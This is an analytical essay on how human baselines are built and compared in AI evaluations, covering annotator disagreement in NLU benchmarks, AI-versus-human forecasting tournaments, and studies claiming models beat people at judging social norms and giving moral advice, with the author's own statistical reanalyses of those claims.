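### Models that learn the pattern

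Labels become predictable when annotators follow habits or when the same kinds of sentence recur. Declerck and colleagues found such a pattern in CB, a task in which the system decides whether a speaker believes a statement. The label is usually "true" when the statement appears word for word in the text, and "false" when it follows a phrase such as "I don't think". They argue that models learn this pattern easily but people find it confusing, because not believing something is different from believing it false. The pattern may well have helped the models, but crowdworkers got nearly all of CB's test questions right, so it can't have confused people much.

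The outside studies that Declerck and colleagues cite are better evidence. BERT appeared to be nearly as good as humans at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but its accuracy fell to chance or below on questions where its usual cues were misleading. Other models saw only the second sentence of each pair and still scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common label. BART answered 76% of one set of questions correctly, but under 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

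These results concern models fine-tuned on large sets of labelled examples. A model that works from a written instruction has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset, unless its training text included the test questions. Early in 2023, ChatGPT without labelled examples scored 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA, far below people on both. Declerck and colleagues left it out of their argument for that reason. Models have improved greatly since then, so the objection about fine-tuning now applies to fewer of the leading systems.

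A model whose score overstates its ability may still match or outperform people, as Declerck and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section. Without tests under fair conditions, they write, "we cannot even claim the opposite", namely that humans still do better than the models.

### The Copenhagen test

WiC's creators had assumed that example sentences from dictionaries separate a word's meanings clearly enough for people to manage without definitions. Declerck and colleagues ran a small test of their own at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, giving 25 participants six WiC questions, also without definitions.

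| Word | The two uses | Gold label | Answers matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | a telephone line that was dead; a dedicated line | same | 11 of 25 |
| love | a mother's love; the theatre as a first love | different | 16 of 25 |
| work | dough that does not work easily; working the phones | different | 16 of 25 |
| fall | falling asleep; falling to pieces | same | 7 of 24 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland; no clear picture of himself | different | 7 of 25 |
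| take | taking sugar in coffee; taking a reading | different | 21 of 25 |

The majority contradicted the gold label on three of the six questions. Overall, 78 of the 149 answers (52%) matched the labels, about what guessing would give.

These six questions are probably not typical of WiC, on which the four original annotators averaged 80%. Declerck and colleagues don't say they chose the questions at random, and the three questions where the majority disagreed with the label also appear in their list of problematic WiC items. If the majority disagreed with one in five WiC labels, six randomly chosen questions would include three or more such labels only about 10% of the time. Many participants may also not have been native English speakers.

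The test still counts against the assumption that the meanings are always clear, since a few counterexamples are enough for that. It can't show how often people would disagree across all of WiC, or how much the human baseline of 80% would change with better labels.

### Disagreement that isn't error

When annotators disagree, researchers usually assume that some of them made mistakes, and take a vote or an average to remove the errors. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets, including MNLI, and asked 50 crowdworkers per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The workers answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs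 with an average of 39 ratings each.

If people differ only through carelessness or difficulty, their ratings of a pair of sentences should form one cluster around the right answer, but if they read the sentences in two different ways, there should be two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that allowed several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

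A single curve fit the ratings well enough for most pairs. For about 20%, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the single-curve model and the model with several curves made different predictions, the latter usually predicted held-out ratings better, so the divisions were not just accidents of who had answered. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

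In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more text. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. This suggests that the disagreement may not be due to missing context, which could lead people to imagine different situations around an isolated sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as preliminary, because longer texts also demand more attention from raters.

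They then converted the slider ratings into the datasets' own categories. On the MNLI pairs, the new majority label matched the original 70.7% of the time, while BERT fine-tuned on MNLI matched it 81.8% of the time. GLUE's crowdworkers had scored 92.4 on MNLI, but they had seen practice questions with the gold labels and chose among the three categories directly. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because using a slider is a different task, but the gap suggests that much of a person's score on such a test comes from knowing how its makers use the labels.

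Real disagreement limits how well people can do when each question has one gold label. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 between two reasonable readings on 20% of a test's questions, and the gold label is always the more common reading. People who make no mistakes and report their own readings will on average score

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

A majority vote of five such people gets 93.7%. A model that has learned which reading is more common gets 100%, eight points above the average person, without understanding any of the sentences better. The model in the earlier example, trained on careless annotators' labels, became better than the annotators at answering the questions, but this one is only better at predicting what most people would say.

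The size of this effect on real tests is uncertain. Two clusters on a slider may both fall within the same category, so people who rate a pair differently can still agree on its label. Where they disagree about the label itself, a fairer test might ask people to predict the most common answer, since that is what the model has learned to do.

### Repairs and what they cost

Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that questions on which people disagree could produce misleading reports of superhuman performance, because a model can learn the usual answer from the training examples while an annotator gives a personal opinion. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

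They propose four requirements for a benchmark. A high score should depend on the skill the test is meant to measure, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test should have enough questions to detect differences that matter, and it should expose harmful social biases. In their view, no benchmark for a difficult and broad language task met all four.

They suggest two ways of dealing with questions on which careful annotators disagree. Developers can discard these questions, which is simple but limits the test to what people agree about. Or developers can account for the disagreement in scoring, either by accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support or by asking models to predict the distribution of annotators' answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski favour predicting the full distribution, as Ying and colleagues later did for moral questions, but this requires many more annotators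 per question.

Larger tests are also expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% requires about a hundred times as many. They assume that each label takes at least 45 seconds and each question takes a minute to write. At $15 an hour, ten labels for each of 500,000 questions would cost about $940,000, and writing the questions would add $125,000. Bowman and Dahl consider this affordable for a field that had spent more than $10 million training a single model, but they expect such investments to be rare.

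They argue against the easier method of keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This guarantees a hard test for a while, but a new model can score well by making different mistakes from the model that developers used to choose the questions. ReCoRD's creators had used a version of this method when they discarded every question a 2018 model could answer.

Bowman and Dahl pay less attention to how researchers test people. They call the existing human scores "serious estimates" and infer from them that models had little room left to improve on these tests. They also write that the same models failed simple questions about the skills being tested and had not reached human-level competence. Both views can be correct if the benchmarks were too easy or too narrow. In that case, better human baselines alone would not have made the claims of superhuman performance convincing.

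### What researchers should report

Declerck and colleagues recommend training annotators properly and paying them more. They also want researchers to report who the annotators were, how they were hired and paid, what instructions they received and how the score was calculated from their answers. Their most useful recommendation may be to publish each person's answers. Readers could then calculate the best, worst and average individual scores, as well as the majority-vote score, instead of depending on whichever one the developers chose. On ImageNet, the image-by-image results for Karpathy and GoogLeNet allowed a sharper comparison than their two error rates did.

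*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, turns much of this into specific requirements. Developers who use a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had during the test, and any differences from the test given to the model. They have to justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Under the rule about summary measures, most of SuperGLUE's human scores would have needed an explanation, because they were majority votes compared with single models as well as ensembles.

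*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies should have to disclose certain information when they use benchmark results to show regulatory compliance, including the credentials and pay of the people who designed the hardest questions. The paper calls transparency "a weak governance instrument" but a precondition for stronger ones. Karpathy's baseline illustrates the weakness, because he described his method in detail and people still kept citing his score as the human error rate.

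In 2025 and 2026, both ARC-AGI-3's developers and Li and colleagues explained how they made their human baselines, but *Eval Factsheets*, a proposed documentation standard, still relied on Karpathy's ImageNet score.

### Individuals and teams in forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of the problems with labels, because forecasts are scored against what actually happened. The results still depend on who takes part and whether their forecasts are combined. In 2026, comparisons differed on whether AI was ahead.

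The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a table from 20 August 2026 with a bot in first place and people in second and third. In September AI systems took the top two places, according to the AFP news agency's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance.

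Winning the Cup is impressive, but finishing first among many entrants depends partly on luck, especially when there are few questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander puts the number of questions at about fifty. A rank also depends on which entrants are counted. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot came 37th in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in about the top 7% of all 551 entrants but only in the top 72% of the 51 who had answered the most questions.

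Metaculus also compares teams in a separate series of tournaments. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters and the bots answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't affect the selection. It combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

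The summer round was closer still, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. But that p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could still be about six points better.

The individual results from the same round look better for people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine of ten in the spring. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because a ranking of many individuals is more likely to misplace someone by luck. Combining forecasts seems to help the bots. In the spring, the best single bot was about 4.5 points behind the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. The differences between these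 team sizes were noisy.

Larger teams of bots did worse. Wilson reports that the median forecast of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, compared with 0.26 for the ten best. Adding weak forecasters can cancel the benefit of combining forecasts, and the same could happen with a large panel of people.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with them. A reader commenting on the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had objected that it was unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

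| Comparison, 2026 | People | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, September | individuals | individual systems | AI first and second |
| Metaculus summer round, individuals | ten professionals | individual bots | four professionals ahead of every bot |
| Metaculus summer round, teams | team of ten professionals | team of the ten best bots | statistical tie |
| Metaculus summer round, all bots | team of ten professionals | team of all 274 bots | professionals ahead by 12.08 points |
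| ForecastBench, July | median of superforecasters | single systems | parity likely |

The reader's objection is sound if the question is whether a model forecasts better than a typical superforecaster, because a model that only equals the group's median is probably more accurate than most of its members. But someone choosing between a group of experts and an AI system needs to know how the model compares with the group. They could also combine several AI systems for much less money than hiring more superforecasters.

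## Studies reporting that models outdo people on moral and social judgment

Researchers can check a forecast against events, but they have no comparable way to check whether it is appropriate to laugh at a job interview, so when they test models on such questions, they usually take people's opinions as the standard. Some measure how closely a model predicts the average opinion, and others ask readers which of two answers they prefer. Models have beaten individual people on both measures. But the people ranged from crowdworkers to a newspaper columnist, and in the most striking result they weren't attempting the same task as the models.

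### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans hired online rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 of them, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The models estimated the average rating that Americans would give each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

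Strimling and colleagues then measured how far each model and each participant was, on average, from the mean human rating.

| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded estimates | Average error | Average error, rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
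| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The rounded estimates give the fairer comparison, because participants could only answer in whole numbers. The abstract uses the unrounded result for GPT-4.5, in which the model outperformed every participant, but the rounded results for the other three models. With rounding, two of the 555 participants outperformed GPT-4.5.

The participants gave their own views rather than predicting the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies and rates it 9 is 4.4 points off the average rating of 4.57, but may know that many others disapprove.

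The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The average rating of a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 points across 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, participants would on average be about 1.6 points from the mean, nearly twice as far as the models. Some of that distance is carelessness, but much of it may be ordinary disagreement, which knowing more about other people would not remove.

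Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is report what they think the shared norm is, more than what they like. This is plausible for a behaviour like belching at a job interview, where people can recognise the norm whatever they think of it, but less convincing where people openly disagree about what the norm should be. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ and suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too. They also note that their results cover only the United States.

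They don't mention leaving a participant's own rating out of the average. If they included it, this slightly favoured people, because one rating among 40 moves the average a fortieth of the way towards itself.

The models' largest errors were odd. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. It rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the movies less appropriate than people did, perhaps because their ratings did not reflect that mumbling disturbs others less than talking does.

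Errors like these can support a much less favourable conclusion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings given by 940 people. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Matthew Grizzard, who led the study, and his colleagues warned against using the models in place of human participants. They compared the models with the average itself, which is a much stricter test than comparing the models' errors with one person's. A single participant's ratings would presumably also have differed clearly from the average in most situations.

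### When people predict the average too

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, addressed the main objection to their first study, that people had been given a different task from the models. This time, 320 people and six models all estimated the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person, so their advantage didn't depend on the difference in task.

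People often gave extreme answers when asked to estimate an average, which probably accounts for part of their disadvantage. An average of many opinions seldom falls at the end of a scale, so someone who correctly senses that most people disapprove of a behaviour can still lose several points by converting that judgment into a 0.

The follow-up also found that the models made similar errors, both across repeated runs of one model and across different models. Averaging their estimates therefore helped little. The first study's data show why. Between any two of its four models, the correlation of their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If n equally accurate models have errors that correlate at ρ, averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by

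√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.49 brings the typical error down to 0.79 times that of a single model, a reduction of about a fifth. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging would cut the typical error in half. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total reduction above 30%.

People's errors varied more from person to person, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Groups that combined people and models did much better than either alone, because the two made different errors. The result that models beat people therefore applies to comparisons with individuals, and even there the researchers would recommend using both.

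Predicting how people rate a behaviour is also easier than predicting what they do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' and people's answers about how observers respond when someone breaks a norm. People tended to favour restraint, while the models predicted more punishment and intervention. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

### Ninety societies

Three of the four researchers then tested whether models know the norms of other countries. Their paper, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. The models again estimated each society's average rating, while people gave their own views. This time the researchers left each person's ratings out of the average used to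 score that person.

| Model | Correlation with a society's average ratings | Average error | Respondents beaten, mean of 90 societies | Lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.85 | 58% | 4% and 99% |

In the 2025 study, the same version of GPT-5 beat at least 97.8% of Americans. In this one, it beat about half the respondents in an average society and no more than 94% in any society, including the United States. Unfamiliar cultures therefore can't fully explain the drop. GPT-5's average error also rose from 9% of the length of the scale to 17%. The two surveys used different scales, scenarios and participants, so it's hard to tell which of these caused the change.

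The share of people a model beats also depends heavily on how it uses the rating scale. All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did, by an average of 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.64 for GPT-5.4. These two were equally good at telling which behaviours a society finds more acceptable, both with correlations of 0.83. But Claude beat 82% of respondents and GPT-5.4 only 46%, probably in large part because Claude rated less severely. Eriksson and colleagues warn against using these percentages to rank the models, which ran with different reasoning settings.

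The models did worse on differences between societies. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. For a given scenario, the estimated and measured ratings correlated across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. A model can score well within a society by using norms that hold almost everywhere, and these models seem to have relied largely on such norms. They distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary activities such as talking.

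When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. Asking in the local language, which the researchers tried for 16 societies, improved accuracy only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed an especially clean comparison, because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic.

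The survey did not use nationally representative samples, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students, which could distort the differences between countries. But the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its results. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related problem in another study, where models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

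### Difficult colleagues and other people's feelings

An earlier study took its answer key from the ratings of 109 experts instead of the average of ordinary people's ratings. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a teamwork test with 12 situations. For each situation, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. Scores could range from −24 to +24.

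The 276 people who took the test were applying to become pilots, and they averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten runs, Microsoft's Copilot 17.5 and you.com's assistant 16.8, all significantly higher. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants. Claude's average was 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants' average, which would put it ahead of roughly 94% of them if their scores follow a bell curve.

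The applicants were a fairly demanding human baseline because they were well educated, had a strong reason to do well, and belonged to a group that usually scores high on such tests. Mittelstädt and colleagues note that they were also younger and more often male than the general population. Claude outscored the applicants, but this doesn't show whether it would outscore one of the experts whose combined ratings determined the answer key.

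The chatbots made some of the same errors in this study too. In one situation, 59% of the applicants identified the best action, but none of the five chatbots did in any of its ten runs. Gemini and you.com's assistant sometimes chose an action as the best in one run and the worst in another. The researchers caution that a high score may reflect Western standards, because the experts were Western. They also caution that recognising a good action doesn't mean a model would behave well.

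*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports a wider gap. Six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the tests' original validation studies, much as SuperGLUE's developers took half of their human scores from earlier papers. Differences in the samples probably can't explain a gap of 25 points. But its exact size means little, because no new participants took the tests under the same conditions as the models.

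### Finding moral values in a text

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared models with people who label text for a living or for research. The task was to decide which, if any, of five moral values a text expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, "Respect your elders" appeals to authority. An annotator doesn't have to agree with the text or judge whether anyone acted rightly.

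The study covered more than 100,000 texts from three existing collections. Skorski and Landowska set the gold labels with a statistical method instead of a majority vote. The method jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and which label is probably right, giving more weight to reliable annotators. They added each language model to the pool as another annotator and ranked the models and people by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on texts that express a value and the accuracy on texts that don't.

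According to the abstract, models "typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators". The table gives the range of percentile ranks for the three main models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick).

| Texts | Human annotators | Human labels per text | Models' percentile on the five values | Models' percentile on "any moral value" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News extracts | 654 crowdworkers | 1.3 | 75 to 98 | 95 to 100 |
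| Tweets | 23 trained annotators | 3.8 | 63 to 100 | 42 to 54 |
| Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 3.4 | 43 to 100 | 14 to 57 |

On the five separate values, the models were at or above the 75th percentile in 38 of 45 cases, so the abstract's summary is fair. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, ranked between the 45th and 81st percentiles on the news extracts.

The last column looks very different. On whether a tweet or Reddit comment expressed any moral value at all, the models were mediocre or poor. The percentile ranks count the model itself, so with six coders the lowest possible rank is one in seven, or the 14th percentile. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick both had that rank, which means that all six coders beat them. (The high figures for news are not good evidence in the other direction, because Skorski and Landowska consider this category unreliable in that collection.)

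False alarms probably explain the poor results. Averaged over the five values and three collections, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content and people missed 52.7%, but the models marked a value as present when it wasn't 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people. A text counts as moral if it has any of the five labels, so each label adds another chance of a false alarm. If the rate were 16% for each value and the errors were independent, 58% of texts without moral content would get at least one wrong label.

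Whether models or people come out ahead here also depends on the measure. If one text in ten expressed a certain value, then at the average error rates the models would be wrong on 16.4% of all texts and people on 14.4%. Balanced accuracy favors the models because it weights the rare moral texts as heavily as all the others combined. It is a reasonable measure for a researcher who wants to find every moral statement, but a poor one if the goal is few false alarms.

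The models' most consistent results are on news, but these may also be the least reliable. Most news extracts had only one human label, while a model labelled all of them. The model's answers could therefore have strongly influenced the estimated right answers that the researchers used to score it. This is less of a concern for the tweets and Reddit comments, which had more than three human labels each.

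Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. This suggests that people miss moral content, although the evidence is one expert's judgment of selected posts. Skorski and Landowska list other limits: the texts are in English and mostly from English-speaking countries, the five values come from a single theory of morality, and the collections have too little information about the annotators to account for differences between groups of people.

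### Advice that readers prefer

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain actions were or weren't wrong, without revealing who had written them. Readers rated GPT-4's explanations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. The comparison used only ten pairs of explanations, and the students may have had little reason to polish theirs.

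*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and three colleagues, compares GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent, the New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the study, 501 American adults rated explanations from GPT-3.5 slightly above those of other participants.

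The headline in The Decoder refers to "human experts", but Dillion and colleagues compared the model with only one, Appiah. Like Karpathy on ImageNet, he is highly capable, but his results can't show how much other ethicists would differ from him. He was also writing for newspaper readers and didn't know that his columns would be rated against a machine's. The paper's title is more careful, claiming only that the model "rivals" an ethicist in "perceived" expertise. But Scientific American quotes the preprint as concluding that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

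Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could partly explain its ratings. They also note that their raters were all American and weren't told that some of the advice came from an AI, though many guessed.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove two weaknesses of such comparisons. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns that earlier researchers used, so Meincke et al. chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to make its style more like his.

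Readers rated the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time, a margin that is only just statistically significant.

| Readers | Choices favouring GPT-4 | Distinguishable from an even split? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people recruited online | 59.6% | yes |
| 69 business students | 51.3% | no |
| 18 academics and clergy | 55.5% | no |

The table gives the number of people in each panel, but only some of them took part in the choice task. Only 11 experts did, so their 55.5% is compatible with a clear preference for either side. The result supports the claim that readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's, but it is weak evidence that experts find a model's advice better.

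In a second experiment with 642 people, knowing the source had some effect on which answer participants preferred. Before seeing any advice, they said they would rather have a human adviser 72.6% of the time. After reading both answers, they preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time when the sources were shown and 46.3% of the time when they were not.

### Irrelevant details and reworded questions

Readers' ratings also depend on how the researchers wrote the dilemmas. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests don't require the model to pick out the morally relevant facts, because a short moral story usually contains only those facts. They ran two experiments to see what difference this makes.

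The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research. Six models and 22 people without philosophical training answered questions about them, such as which features were morally relevant and what further information would help. The researchers then asked 590 other people to compare pairs of answers on five aspects of moral reasoning. No model did significantly worse than people on any of them, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its lead was modest even on its strongest aspect, identifying the relevant features, where the estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer to a person's about 58% of the time.

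Each story had four to six human answers, and Kilov and colleagues used only the one they judged best. So the models matched or beat a selected layperson, which is a higher standard than the average participant. Kilov and colleagues still consider it a low standard for claims of expertise. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen the published stories during training.

The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered morally. The first experiment's stories were neither new nor cluttered, so the new material and the added details could both have contributed to the reversal. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may handle irrelevant details much better. The experiment is still good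 evidence that success on tidy stories doesn't guarantee success on messier ones.

Kilov and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models had "superhuman" scores on collections of ethical questions but made basic errors that people rarely make. In that study, rewording a question without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

The effect of a prompt's wording depends on the task. Eriksson and colleagues tried two other versions of their prompt, one with a direct question and one with a scale from 0 to 100, and all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. On moral dilemmas, the form of the question can affect the verdict. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models, unlike people, favoured one side of a yes-or-no question regardless of what "yes" meant. The models also preferred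 inaction to action more strongly than people did. A model that leans towards "no" could give that answer both to someone who asks whether to report a colleague's mistake and to someone who asks whether to keep quiet about it.

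## What the earlier disputes imply for claims about moral raters

The disputes over ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE were mostly about which people researchers had compared with the models and what they had asked those people to do. Both problems recur in studies of moral and social judgment. Those studies also face a new difficulty, because nobody can settle a disputed moral question by asking an expert, the way Shankar and colleagues could ask a dog-show judge about a difficult breed.

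### Losing to seven people after beating nearly everyone

In the first study by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than nearly all of the 555 participants. The averaged ratings of a small group of those participants could still be closer than GPT-4.5's.

Suppose that people's ratings of a scenario scatter around the population average with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what the study's figures imply, and that a model's typical error is 0.8 points. ("Typical" here means the root of the average squared error, so that it is comparable with a standard deviation.) The average rating of n independent people has a typical error of

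2/√n.

That is 0.82 points for six people and 0.76 for seven, so a panel of seven beats the model.

A single rater would almost certainly be less accurate than the model over the 50 scenarios each participant rated. If the rater's and the model's errors both follow bell curves, the rater would come closer than the model on about 24% of scenarios. Over 50 scenarios, however, the rater would be off by 1.6 points on average and the model by 0.64, and luck would typically change this difference by less than 0.2 points.

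The share of people beaten is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is. A model with a typical error of 1.2 points would beat more than 99% of such raters over 50 scenarios, yet it would lose to the average of three of them. A more informative measure is the number of people whose average would be as accurate as the model, which is (2/error)². Models with errors of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 would all beat nearly everyone individually, but they would match the averages of about 3, 6 and 25 people.

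Strimling and colleagues report average absolute errors of 0.68 to 0.87 points, which are about a fifth smaller than typical errors in the sense used here. These errors also include some uncertainty in the average human rating. With adjustments for both, a panel would need about four people to beat Claude Sonnet 4 and seven to beat GPT-4.5. These are rough estimates, because Strimling and colleagues compared the models only with individuals. In the later study of 90 societies, GPT-5 beat only about half of the respondents in an average society, so a panel of two might be enough to beat it.

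A model can be less accurate than the combined ratings of seven people and still be very useful. Collecting seven ratings for each of 555 scenarios would take 78 people rating 50 scenarios each, and a model can produce its estimates at a much lower cost. But anyone who claims that models know a society's norms better than its members do should specify how many members' combined ratings the model outperforms.

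### Raters who share a bias

The panel's advantage depends on its members making different errors. Suppose they all come from a group whose average rating typically differs from the population's by b points. The panel's typical error is then

√(b² + 4/n).

Adding people reduces only the second term. The table shows how many people a panel would need to beat the model whose typical error is 0.8 points.

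| Typical gap between the group's average and the population's | Smallest panel that beats the model |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| 0.4 points | 9 |
| 0.6 points | 15 |
| 0.7 points | 27 |
| 0.8 points or more | no panel is large enough |

Gaps like these are likely when researchers recruit from a narrow group. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined the data used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. Where the data sources described their annotators, most identified as white and American. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi's answers tend to follow the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from.

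Strimling and colleagues used the average rating from one pool of Americans hired online as the answer key. A new panel from that pool would share any bias in the key, which helps the panel. But if the pool is more tolerant than other Americans, the key is too tolerant, and a model that reproduces the difference also gets credit for it.

People can also share a habit of answering, such as giving extreme ratings when asked to predict an average. If everyone rates a disapproved behaviour 0 and the true average is 1.5, averaging their answers doesn't reduce the error. Most of the errors people made in the follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, must have varied from person to person, since combining their estimates helped so much.

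### Stating a view and predicting the average

Suppose 60% of people would rate a behaviour 8 and the other 40% would rate it 2, so the average is 5.6. Measured against that average, people who state their own views are off by either 2.4 or 3.6 points, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5.6 makes no error, so it scores better than the people without knowing anything they don't, even though nobody holds that view.

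GLUE's crowdworkers had a similar problem with the Quora pairs, where researchers scored them against a rule nobody had taught them. But the crowdworkers were at least trying to match the labels. The participants in the first norms study weren't trying to match anything, so treating their distance from the average as an error is even harder to justify.

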